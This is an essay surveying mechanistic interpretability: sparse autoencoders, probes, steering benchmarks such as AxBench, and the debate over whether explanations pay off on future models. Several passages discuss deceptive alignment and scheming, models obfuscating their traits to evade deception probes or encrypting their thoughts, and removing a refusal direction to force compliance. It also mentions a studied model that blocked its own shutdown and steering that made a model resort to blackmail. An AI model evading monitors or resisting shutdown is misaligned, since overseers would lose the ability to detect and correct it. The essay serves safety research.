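# The argument that mechanistic explanations of AI models pay off on future models rather than in fixes today

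## Explanations of model failures, and why many have not led to better fixes

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. Researchers mostly study large language models, which are neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by an automatic training process. Developers design that process, but they do not choose what the network learns to compute, and mostly do not know what it has learned. Interpretability researchers try to find out, often in the hope of making models safer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the whole field and centres on whether understanding how models work makes them safer.

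Researchers can now sometimes trace a failure to particular parts of a model's internals. But changing those parts often fixes the failure no better than an ordinary instruction or further training does. One defence of the research is that its practical value will come later, on more capable models.

### What an explanation consists of

A model's internals are two sets of numbers: its weights, which are set during training, and its activations, which the model computes for each input. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, splits a question about LeBron James into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through 26 layers. Those lists are activations. A feature is a pattern or direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept, such as a direction that becomes active whenever the text is about baseball. A circuit is a set of connected parts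 that together carry out a behaviour. In Gemma 2, some components gather a person's name into its last token, and components in later layers extract a fact about that person from the token and move it to where the answer will start. A mechanistic explanation describes how a model produces its behaviour in these terms.

Features come without labels, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling them apart. It is a small extra network that takes an activation *x*, encodes it as a much longer list *z* in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds *x* from *z*:

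*z* = σ(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc),  *x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

Here σ is a function that sets small values to zero. Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₀, the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the number of active entries. Each entry of *z* is a candidate feature, and the matching part of *W*_dec gives its direction. Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, contains SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2, some with about 16,000 features. Training doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent, so a person or, more usually, another language model has to label them afterwards.

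A probe is a small classifier for a concept the researcher picks in advance. It learns from labelled activations, such as those from a few thousand prompts that people have marked as harmful or harmless. A steering vector changes behaviour instead of detecting it. The researcher replaces an activation *x* with *x* + α*d*, where *d* is a direction and α the strength. If *d* is a baseball direction and the model is writing a poem, the poem will mention baseball. The baseline is the simpler method that any of these techniques has to beat, which for the poem is typing "write a poem about baseball". A fix reduces a failure without unacceptable damage elsewhere. Retraining that stops a model from inventing birthplaces for strangers is a fix if the model can still give LeBron James's birthplace, but not if it now refuses every question about birthplaces.

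### Known and unknown names

That last example is close to a real case. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) investigated why a language model sometimes makes up facts about a person or a film (hallucinates) and at other times answers that it does not know.

They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 for facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. Then they read the activations at the last token of each name and scored every SAE feature by the difference between how often it was active on known names and how often on unknown ones. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name, so that a feature that worked only for basketball players would rank low.

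Two features stood out. One was active on names the model could identify, such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and the other on names it could not, such as a player called Wilson Brown, a film called *20 Angry Men* and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The best features of this kind were in the middle layers, and the team found similar ones in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another company.

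A feature may accompany a behaviour without causing it, so Ferrando and colleagues tested the "known" and "unknown" features by steering the model with each. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Without steering, the model declined to answer some of them. With the "unknown" feature turned up, it declined nearly all of them, and also declined a question about a famous basketball player. With the "known" feature turned up, refusals fell slightly, and the model made up an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it had previously declined. When the team altered the weights so that no component could write in the "unknown" direction, refusals dropped sharply.

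They also traced the effect further into the model. When they turned up the "unknown" feature, the later components that retrieve facts about a name attended to it less. The SAEs were trained on the base model, before any chat training, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat model. Chat training seems to have linked refusal to a recognition signal that the base model already had.

This explains one kind of hallucination rather well, but it is a poor remedy because steering pushes every question the same way. Turning it up makes the model deny knowing famous people, and turning it down makes the model invent answers. A fix would have to act only where the model is about to go wrong. Ferrando and colleagues did look for a warning signal and found a feature, in an earlier Gemma model, that separated right from wrong answers with a score of 73.2, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.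 The feature is informative, but a safeguard built on it would raise many false alarms. The paper's main text does not compare steering with retraining or with an instruction to admit ignorance. Google had already used retraining. According to the technical report on Gemma 2, which the paper quotes, training on examples of refusals improved factuality scores, and nobody needed the two features to write those examples.

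Neel Nanda, a co-author of the study, leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025, he and colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* to explain the team's turn towards work it can test on practical tasks. They judge that the entity study mattered less for what it revealed about hallucination than as evidence that SAEs are a good way to discover things, because researchers had found the two features without looking for them.

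### Steering against prompting

One case is weak evidence, and for years the field had few head-to-head comparisons. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) provided a large one. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, from the published labels of Gemma Scope's own features. Each method had to get the model to include a given concept in its answers to everyday instructions. Methods that learn from examples got 144 per concept, half of which showed the concept.

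Another language model then rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three counts: whether the concept appeared, whether the answer followed the instruction, and whether it read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. For steering methods, the team used half the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to measure the result.

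| Method | How it changes the model | Mean score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction, written by another model, to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Light fine-tuning that edits activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Light fine-tuning that adds small weight matrices | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction per concept, learned from the examples | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Steering vector: average activation with the concept minus average without | 0.239 |
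| SAE | Steering along the matching SAE feature | 0.165 |

SAEs also did badly at detecting concepts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, an ordinary probe scored 0.940 and the SAE feature 0.695. Choosing the feature using the labelled examples raised its detection score to 0.917 but did not improve steering, which scored 0.157. It seems that a feature can detect a concept accurately and still be poor for steering.

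The results by model count against the expectation that the gap between SAE steering and prompting will close as models grow. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model, while SAE steering stayed between 0.14 and 0.19 on both. Two models from one family are weak evidence of a trend, but better models follow instructions better, which makes prompting harder to beat.

Wu and colleagues conceded that shallow labels explained part of the SAEs' poor results, and the replies addressed this. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguished features that respond to the input from features that affect the output, and found that few do both. As a quick test for the second kind, they turned each feature up once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checked whether the words it should promote became more likely. Using only the features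 that did best on this test, they reached steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 on the two layers of Gemma 2 9B, where AxBench had reported 0.191 and 0.140. Their scores are close to LoRA's (0.602 and 0.580) and about half of prompting's (1.075 and 1.072).

Selection does improve the scores, but by less than it first appears. When Arad and colleagues reran the experiment without selection, they already got 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they had drawn different instructions or because the rating model is unstable. Compared with those scores, selection multiplied the score by about 1.9 on one layer and 1.2 on the other. Selection also drops every concept whose feature fails the test, whereas the prompting figures cover the full list.

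*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), by Xu Wang and colleagues, chose features by how far they shift the model's confidence in its next token, and beat both unselected SAE steering and Arad's test on three models. Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026) focused on the labels instead. They matched SAE features to the tags that users put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each. Steering matched AxBench's LoRA figure on several forums but still trailed prompting, which had also improved on the simpler labels. In August 2026, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* reported that the usual practice of taking the features with the highest statistical scores still misses the most effective ones.

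So AxBench understated what SAEs can do, but prompting still outperforms them after nearly two years of replies. How much that matters depends on the task. The task in AxBench is to make a model bring up a topic, and Jørgensen and Hansen observe that this can seem unfair, since developers train chat models to follow prompts. A failure that persists when the user asks the model to stop would be a harder test for prompting. But Jørgensen and Hansen also call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" to the model, more useful in research than in a product.

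### Probes on unfamiliar data

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They chose a task on which they thought SAEs should have an advantage. A probe that reads all of a model's activations can learn accidental patterns in its training data, such as the punctuation in one dataset, and then fail on new data. A probe limited to a few SAE features, each representing a recognisable concept, should be less prone to such mistakes.

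The probes' training set had 4,046 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. Some of the harmful ones contained jailbreaks, text that tricks a model into complying. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding passage. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected it to beat ordinary probes. They suspected that SAEs trained mainly on web text lacked features for chat, so they trained them further on conversations, which closed about half of the gap. An ordinary probe also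 did worse on the SAE's reconstruction *x̂* than on the original *x*, which shows that the reconstruction had lost information the task needed.

Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably over-invested in SAEs, and they moved their own basic research to other topics. They did credit SAE features with quickly revealing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as ending in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison. This slightly favoured the ordinary probes, which might otherwise have learned those differences.

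Even the exception is doubtful, because *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs were about as good at exposing accidental correlations and bad data. The main experiments covered conditions in which a probe might need help, namely scarce data, imbalanced classes, wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs. SAE probes did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent gain. In a companion post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team described repeatedly seeing promising results for SAEs, only for the advantage to disappear after a serious search for a strong baseline.

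Google DeepMind still rates SAEs highly for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, and cites the entity features as one example. The team advises researchers who already know what they are looking for to build a dataset for it instead.

### The position in 2026

Nothing published since has overturned these results. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, still cite AxBench as evidence that prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering, and their checklist for useful work includes beating those two baselines. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, raises a more basic doubt. It used artificial data whose true features were known, and three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. An SAE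 can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. However, most of the steering and probing evidence comes from Gemma 2 models of 2 or 9 billion parameters, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and nearly all of it concerns SAEs, one of several interpretability tools.

The researcher Sam Marks thinks people have drawn too narrow a lesson from the DeepMind results. In an exchange about them, he argued that when a method that doesn't use interpretability wins, the result counts against the need for interpretability as a whole. He counted ordinary probes as non-interpretability methods when people use them only as classifiers. In reply, the DeepMind side largely agreed, but added that while simple methods can answer many questions about why a model did something today, they may not continue to do so as models change.

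## The case that understanding pays off later

Many researchers who expect explanations to pay off later, rather than in better fixes today, favour ambitious interpretability, which aims for a complete and rigorous understanding of how a network works. Pragmatic interpretability instead uses whatever method works on safety-relevant tasks and measures its progress by those tasks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a recent split in the field between these two camps. Google DeepMind's team supported the pragmatic approach in a December 2025 post, and an OpenAI researcher published a case for the ambitious approach the same month.

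### Gao's debugger

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, wrote *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) as a personal statement. Gao accepts that less ambitious methods may give more immediate value, but gives two reasons to try to understand models anyway.

One reason is that understanding a model's internals can make its behaviour easier to diagnose. Testing a model by its outputs is like debugging a program with print statements, where each added line displays one value at one point. Each run gives the programmer only a little information, which can be misleading. A debugger pauses the program and lets the programmer look at everything in it. Gao says this exposes, all at once, wrong assumptions that the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao thinks the difference matters most when rival hypotheses predict the same behaviour, such as when researchers want to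 know whether a model is scheming, that is, pretending to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own.

Comparing interpretability tools to debuggers overstates what the existing tools can do. A debugger displays a program's variables exactly, under names that a programmer chose, but nobody chose names for a model's features, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. Gao acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that researchers can devise.

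The other reason concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Gao expects AGI to look very different from current models and so wants knowledge that applies beyond them. If developers adjust a model by trial and error until it behaves well, without knowing why the fix worked, they cannot tell when it will stop working. Gao compares this to fixing broken software by switching settings on and off. If developers know why a method works, it is more likely to keep working, or they are at least more likely to see the failure coming.

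The hallucination study suggests what such a warning could look like. Training on refusals made Gemma 2 more factual, but that result alone is weak evidence that the same training would help a model of another design. The explanation is that chat training seems to have linked refusal to an existing signal for unfamiliar names. If so, the training should help less where a model has no such signal, or where it recognises a name but doesn't know the fact in question. A developer could check for both before relying on the training. Nobody has yet reported using the finding this way.

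Gao's expectation about AGI also creates a difficulty for the argument, because the more a future model differs from today's, the less likely it is to contain any particular circuit that researchers find now. The explanations therefore have to be general enough to apply to later models, and Gao's post gives no example of one that has helped researchers foresee a later model's failure. Gao instead compares risks, arguing that many pragmatic methods are certain to break at some point and that their users are hoping they last long enough. Gao admits that full understanding might prove impossible but thinks the payoff would be large enough to justify the bet.

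### The ceiling on optimising against a signal

A reader of Gao's post offered a different argument, which doesn't depend on AGI having an unfamiliar design. Many safety methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it. Suppose a developer has a probe for deception and discards every version of a model that sets it off. Any version that remains is either honest or deceptive in a way the probe misses. Training directly against the probe is riskier, because each update favours whatever lowers the probe's reading, and hiding deception lowers it just as removing deception does. When a model comes to hide a property from a detector, this is called obfuscation. Selecting among finished versions causes obfuscation more slowly than training does, but the commenter expects it to limit every method of this kind.

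The commenter argued that ambitious interpretability should have a higher ceiling for two reasons. People who understand what has gone wrong can correct the cause, whereas a probe only lets them lower its reading. A fuller understanding may also be harder to evade, even under the same pressure. The commenter thought current lines of research could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Another reader considered even this too optimistic, since a model might in effect encrypt its thoughts and pass every test, leaving nothing for anyone to oversee.

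Unlike Gao's debugger comparison, the argument explains why a method that performs better today might perform worse later. But the ceiling comes from optimising against a signal, and developers can optimise against a detailed circuit too. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared interpretability to the test set that engineers keep back to check a model after training. He advised developers against training production models on features or circuits, and even against consulting them too often during one production run, because each look passes a little information about the test into training.

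Amodei's warning covers the tools that ambitious researchers want to build. So understanding raises the limit on what can be achieved only if people use it to find a cause and then repair that cause by other means, or if it is so complete that nothing in a model can stay hidden. The commenter suggested the second only as a possibility.

### Earlier versions of the argument

The idea that interpretability will matter most for future systems predates today's chatbots. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger summarized the thinking of Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Hubinger listed four benefits in Olah's order of importance. First, developers could audit a finished model and, if it had learned something dangerous, discard it and try again. Second, they could design models deliberately instead of by trial and error.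 Third, they could give a model feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer itself. Fourth, they could use a model as a "microscope", reading out what it had learned about the world without letting it act.

Olah also thought that a little understanding would change what people worry about. Someone who has only seen bridges made from piles of wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one. After seeing an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they would be alarmed by a bridge that nobody had analysed.

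Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, published in March 2022, lists 19 such arguments. A small discussion group scored them, though Nanda warned readers not to take the scores seriously. The top-scoring argument was "force-multiplier on alignment research", the idea that looking inside a model shows researchers why it gives bad answers and so speeds up their work. Auditing for deception came second and better prediction of future systems seventh. Nanda has since become much stricter about how to pursue these benefits, and his team at Google DeepMind now asks for results on practical tasks.

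Amodei's 2025 essay brought the argument to its widest audience. It described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and proposed as a goal an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably catch a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, try to fix the problems with ordinary training, and scan again. Amodei expected such a scan within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He acknowledged a gap between theory and practical value. His best evidence that it could be closed was an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

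His later essays put less weight on interpretability advancing fast enough on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked developers to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still listed people's ability to look inside a model as one of the factors that determine whether they lose control of it.

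### Research without a plan

The arguments above all predict a use for interpretability, but another defence holds that researchers shouldn't have to. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, criticised the arguments on Nanda's list and wanted DeepMind and OpenAI to write down what they expected their interpretability work to achieve. In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed. He called this the wrong way to reason about new science, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. He argued that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. Ngo wrote that interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of how neural networks learn, and that this was reason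 enough to do it. He conceded that too many junior researchers had probably chosen it.

Charbel-Raphaël answered that this proves too much, because an appeal to unforeseeable benefits supports any research at all. It can't help anyone choose between interpretability and something else, which only the details of each research programme can do. This seems right in general. Ngo made a stronger case when he turned to details. He pointed to superposition, in which models store more concepts than they have neurons, and to induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Another participant cited a model that learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello and built an internal model of the game. These findings are about neural networks in general, so they could still apply to later models. A sceptic in the same discussion replied that everyone would like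 to understand neural networks, but most current research wasn't doing it in a way likely to help safety soon.

Charbel-Raphaël later became more hopeful about the field, mainly because of SAEs. The results on steering and probes weaken that reason.

David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, made the best-known recent defence of curiosity in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), after organisers of a December 2025 workshop asked for his opinion of the Google DeepMind post. In his account, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were doing pragmatic work in 1600, grinding fine glass into lenses for spectacles. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker, Hans Lipperhey, applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard of it the next year, built his own, and soon improved its magnification from three times to twenty. He showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, and the senators doubled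 his salary. He then turned the instrument on the sky, which Bau says he had no practical reason to do, and found moons around Jupiter. The discovery helped to change how people understood the universe.

A reader named Davi objected that this made Galileo's act look like idle curiosity. Davi wrote that Galileo had long struggled with the great questions of his time and looked up because he hoped to help answer them. Bau agreed that some questions matter more than others and said he didn't mean to recommend random musing. He also expanded the essay with context about Copernicus, who had proposed sixty years earlier that the Earth goes round the Sun.

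In the corrected story, Galileo had no application in mind, but he did have a disputed question and an instrument that could produce evidence on it. This supports a different standard, which curiosity-driven interpretability could meet without promising a product. A researcher would have to name the open question that a finding bears on. That is less demanding than Charbel-Raphaël's written plan and more demanding than Ngo's general case. The story also shows that practical work can help science, since craftsmen with customers made the lenses and the first spyglass. A participant in the 2023 discussion made much the same point about modern telescopes, which depend on the work of watchmakers, gunsmiths and opticians who didn't care about astronomy.

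Bau's aim also differs from Gao's. He wants to know what thinking is, and would pursue the question even without a practical reason. A researcher can accept that aim and still doubt that the answers will make AI safer.

Another weakness of historical examples is that people choose them after the success. To encourage discouraged colleagues, Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists successful fields that people once thought obscure and irrelevant: theoretical physics before the atomic bomb, number theory before modern encryption, information theory before digital communication, and neural networks until recently. Estimating the chances for interpretability would also require the fields that looked just as irrelevant and stayed that way, but such lists leave those out. The examples show that dismissing a field is risky, which is mostly what Potts uses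 them for, but they don't support his stronger claim that deep causal theories always lead to transformative techniques and products.

Potts thought interpretability had not come close to making AI safer. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had become extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and developers corrected it by changing its training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, none of this relied on analysing the model's circuits. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would for now rely on massive adversarial testing of its behaviour. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he thought those tests would inevitably start to fail as the stakes rose and the situations became more adversarial.

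A 2026 forum post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, adds a reason to expect too little patience with research that pays off later. It argues that when researchers must beat simpler baselines, the work that survives is whatever beat them, whether or not it produced understanding. This selection effect would explain why useful understanding is scarce, but it can't show that researchers would produce such understanding under a different requirement. Even Orgad and colleagues, who want the field to judge explanations by what they let people do, don't ask every project for immediate results.

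### The premises

Put together, the defence needs roughly six claims:

1. More capable models will have serious failures that the simple methods of their day neither reveal nor repair.
2. Researchers can find explanations in today's models that are correct and say more than behaviour alone does.
3. Some of that work will carry over to the later models, as a finding, a method or a principle.
4. Developers will be able to turn it into a better decision, such as a repair, a different way of training or a refusal to release a model.
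5. It will be ready before they have to decide.
6. They could not get the same benefit more cheaply, either by another kind of research or by starting later.

If all six claims are true, the research can be worth doing now even though it doesn't beat any baseline today. But if each claim had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be only about 12 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, and a 12 per cent chance of success may well justify the research if the alternative is losing control of a powerful system. Gao presents the research as a bet, so showing that success is improbable doesn't refute the argument. A critic would have to show that the odds are much lower still, or that the money and people would do more good elsewhere.

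Defenders argue mostly for the first claim. Gao and Potts both expect simple methods to fail eventually, and Barez and colleagues agree that tests and training based on behaviour cannot be trusted against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while holding other aims. For steering, the evidence so far suggests the opposite, since prompting did better on the larger of AxBench's two models. The sixth claim gets the least attention. Baselines will improve too, and the 2023 discussion included a rival proposal to develop a mathematical theory of deep learning directly and use interpretability to find where the theory fails. Ngo thought such theories would struggle to connect networks with the real world, which is the kind of argument the sixth claim needs.

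### Three routes to a payoff

The third and fourth claims can come true in several ways, and people who defend a later payoff often switch between them without saying so. An explanation might tell researchers something that still holds in later models (transfer). It might help developers choose between training methods. Or the research behind it might reveal failures that simpler methods miss (detection). All three require something to carry over to later models, but they differ in how much.

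Transferring a specific finding has the strictest requirement, because later models must contain the same structure or a recognisably similar one. A principle can still hold when models change more than that. Nanda's 2022 example was that induction heads appear suddenly during training, which shows that models can gain abilities in jumps. A regularity like that might help researchers extrapolate, much as they already extrapolate a model's overall performance from its size. A method carries over if it works on the new model with a manageable amount of effort.

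Olah had noticed that a stronger image model had clearer concepts than a weaker one, and he expected models to become easier to interpret until they reached about human level. After that, their concepts might stay crisp but become alien to people. On this view, understanding today's models would help explain later ones for a while, then become less useful, perhaps when it matters most.

Dario Amodei, who champions this defence, has made a comparison that is awkward for it. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei wrote that studying alignment risks in the models of 2023 felt like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models couldn't yet deceive or act coherently. He was explaining why he thought a call for a pause that year had come too early. The comparison doesn't undermine general facts about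 how networks store concepts. But if it is right, explanations of *misbehaviour* from that period are unlikely to transfer to later models, and today's explanations may look just as limited in three years.

Using explanations to choose better training methods has different requirements. Two methods must produce models that behave alike in tests but differ inside, and the explanation must show which difference matters. Developers must then be free to choose the better method, without optimising so hard on the explanation that it stops being informative. For example, a participant in the 2023 discussion thought that current models probably weren't deceptively aligned, but observed that people credit this to different properties of current training and so disagree about which ones developers should keep. Looking inside the models might settle that disagreement. The lesson about the training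 method must hold at larger scale, even if no feature or circuit recurs in later models.

Detecting failures depends least on today's findings carrying over to future models, because auditors can examine each new model from scratch. For this to be useful, a failure must leave traces in the model's activations but not in its answers or written reasoning, a tool must pick up those traces without constant false alarms, and the model must not have learned to hide them. Amodei justifies this approach by comparing asking a deceptive model about itself to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one.

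In 2022 Nanda thought a model would find it hard to hide its thoughts from interpretability tools. A model gets no feedback on how its thoughts look to someone examining its internals, so it would be like a person trying to outwit aliens who read minds by some unknown method. Others in his discussion group imagined a model that prepares habits in advance and acts on them, without having an openly deceptive thought at the moment of deceiving. The group also disagreed about whether developers could safely use these tools in training, which Nanda doubted.

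The routes have different requirements, so one can fail while another succeeds. Auditors might use features that exist in only one model to find that model's hidden aim. A general law about how abilities emerge might hold for a decade without helping anyone detect a lie. Detection can also succeed without mechanistic explanation. If a probe can catch a failure from the model's activations and nobody needs to know how the model produces it, that success does little to support the argument that mechanistic explanations pay off later.

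### How much understanding is enough

Much of the defence describes the benefits of full understanding, but researchers have only partial understanding and may never have more. A critical reader of Gao's post made this objection by considering three possible goals. The first is for one person to be able to answer any question about an AI system, which is out of reach because models absorb more of the world's detail than a human mind can hold. The second is to answer one question at a time, with plenty of time for each, but a perfect answer must still show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires all the detail. The third is to give answers that are merely much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods, and the reader wondered what would still make that work ambitious. Even this goal is hard to reach, because some model components work against the rest and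 others compensate when researchers disable a part.

Amodei holds that understanding comes in degrees and that every advance makes problems easier to diagnose. Whether he is right depends on the goal. Partial tools can find a fault, since that takes only enough understanding to recognise it, but declaring a model free of faults takes nearly complete coverage. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the identified features covered about 3 per cent of the model's concepts at best, and a dangerous tendency could easily lie in the rest.

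The claim that full understanding resists obfuscation has the same problem, since any hidden behaviour would be in the part of the model nobody has explained. Gao's early warning is an intermediate case. Developers can know why one safety method works without understanding the whole model, but they need to know that they have found every mechanism the method relies on. Another reader of the post, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might end up with separate explanations for separate kinds of input and none for the model as a whole. Such explanations could still expose many faults, but they would give little warning about a new kind of input or a new model.

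The critical reader still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue, and thought many of them were more likely than pragmatic work to remain useful for very different AI systems. The reader objected to justifying work by how valuable its goal would be when that goal is probably impossible.

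## The case for demanding results on present tasks, and the case for expecting no payoff

Critics of this defence have different objections. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind thinks interpretability can help with future models, but wants researchers to show progress towards that on tasks they can run today. Others doubt that explaining a model's mechanisms will ever be useful enough to justify the effort. People often cite these critics together, but only the doubters recommend doing much less interpretability research.

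### Proxy tasks

Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs. For the first half of the year, the team judged them by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations for a given number of active features. Accuracy improved, but the researchers couldn't say how small the error needed to be, or what an SAE with a slightly smaller error could do that the old one couldn't. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he had not learned much in those months. The team learned more once it tested SAEs on tasks they could fail, such as detecting harmful requests.

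A proxy task is one that researchers can test on today's models and that is meant to track progress on a problem they expect in future ones. To find one, they start with a story about how their work would help AGI go well, for example by catching a model that is scheming. They then pick a smaller goal along the way, which the team calls a North Star, such as identifying hidden goals in powerful future systems. Nobody can experiment on those systems yet, so the researchers look for a stand-in. They might train a hidden goal into a current model and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism.

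The team judges a proxy task by asking researchers to imagine having solved it. If success would not convince them that they were closer to the North Star, they need a different task.

A proxy task can also test understanding. Researchers who say they know why a model deceives users can predict the smallest prompt change that would stop it, then try that change. They can also predict the effect of altering the model's internals. For example, members of the team had claimed that refusal depends on a single direction in the activations, which implies that removing the direction should make a model comply with harmful requests. The team wants such predictions to be about behaviour, and it counts a steering vector that makes a model resort to blackmail more often as better evidence than a feature with a plausible label.

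The team advises starting every task with the methods that take the least effort: prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probes and steering vectors. It advises this even when researchers chose the problem because they thought only interpretability could solve it, since they may be wrong. When the team investigated why a model had blocked its own shutdown, it read the model's reasoning, reworded the prompt and stopped there because that had worked. The team also wants new methods, but only for tasks on which the standard ones have failed.

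The team lets researchers follow their curiosity for a set period, aiming for two weeks. They then have to find a task that shows they have learned something. If they can't, they may extend the period once, try another approach, or drop the project.

One of the team's examples came from a project on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model word by word with the base model it came from, and found that their predictions were mostly similar. The big differences came at the start of certain sentences, especially those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could correct itself fairly well, which suggested that reasoning training had mostly taught the model *when* to backtrack. To test this, they let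 the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The test grew out of exploratory work, and it supported a claim about what training does without having to beat a rival method.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works with fewer constraints. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a last check but not much help during the research. One project he supervised began by asking, vaguely, what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. After a month or two without a clear goal, the researchers found a direction in the activations that seemed to track the character. This gave them their first task, which was to test whether holding that direction at a high value made the model harder to jailbreak. The DeepMind researchers accept that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started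 with a proxy task. They credit Lindsey's success to good judgement and early access to new frontier models, which they expect most of their readers to lack. They may be right, but a group they consider unusually successful at exploration doesn't follow their rule.

### What counts as evidence of later value

The DeepMind researchers say that their ultimate goal is nearly always to work with future models that will differ from today's in many ways, and that this is why they need proxies. Gao and Nanda both want tools that will work on systems nobody has built yet, but they disagree about which results today count as evidence of progress toward such tools.

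Nanda's team wants to judge ambitious work like any other work, by what it achieves on tasks. The team would welcome a complicated method from ambitious research if the method verifiably worked. It objects to treating a smaller reconstruction error as progress in itself.

Gao agrees that a field needs feedback but thinks ambitious research already has it. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposes two kinds of measurement. To check the explanation of a feature, researchers use it to predict when the feature will be active, put the predicted values into the model in place of the real ones, and see whether the model still performs as well. To check a circuit, they disable everything outside it and see whether the model can still do the task.

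Gao reports rapid progress on circuits. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model picks the right one of two names to complete a sentence. Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team found these circuits in new models it had trained to be easy to interpret, so part of the simplicity comes from the models. Gao admits that this makes the comparison harder, but guesses that researchers can extend the technique to existing models.

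Nanda says that research has to be both true and useful, and each camp measures one of the two. Passing Gao's test is good evidence that an explanation of a circuit is true, but no evidence that anyone can use it. Success on a task shows that a method is useful on a current model, sometimes without showing why it works. The argument for a later payoff depends on explanations being true and also useful on a model that doesn't exist yet, which neither measurement tests directly.

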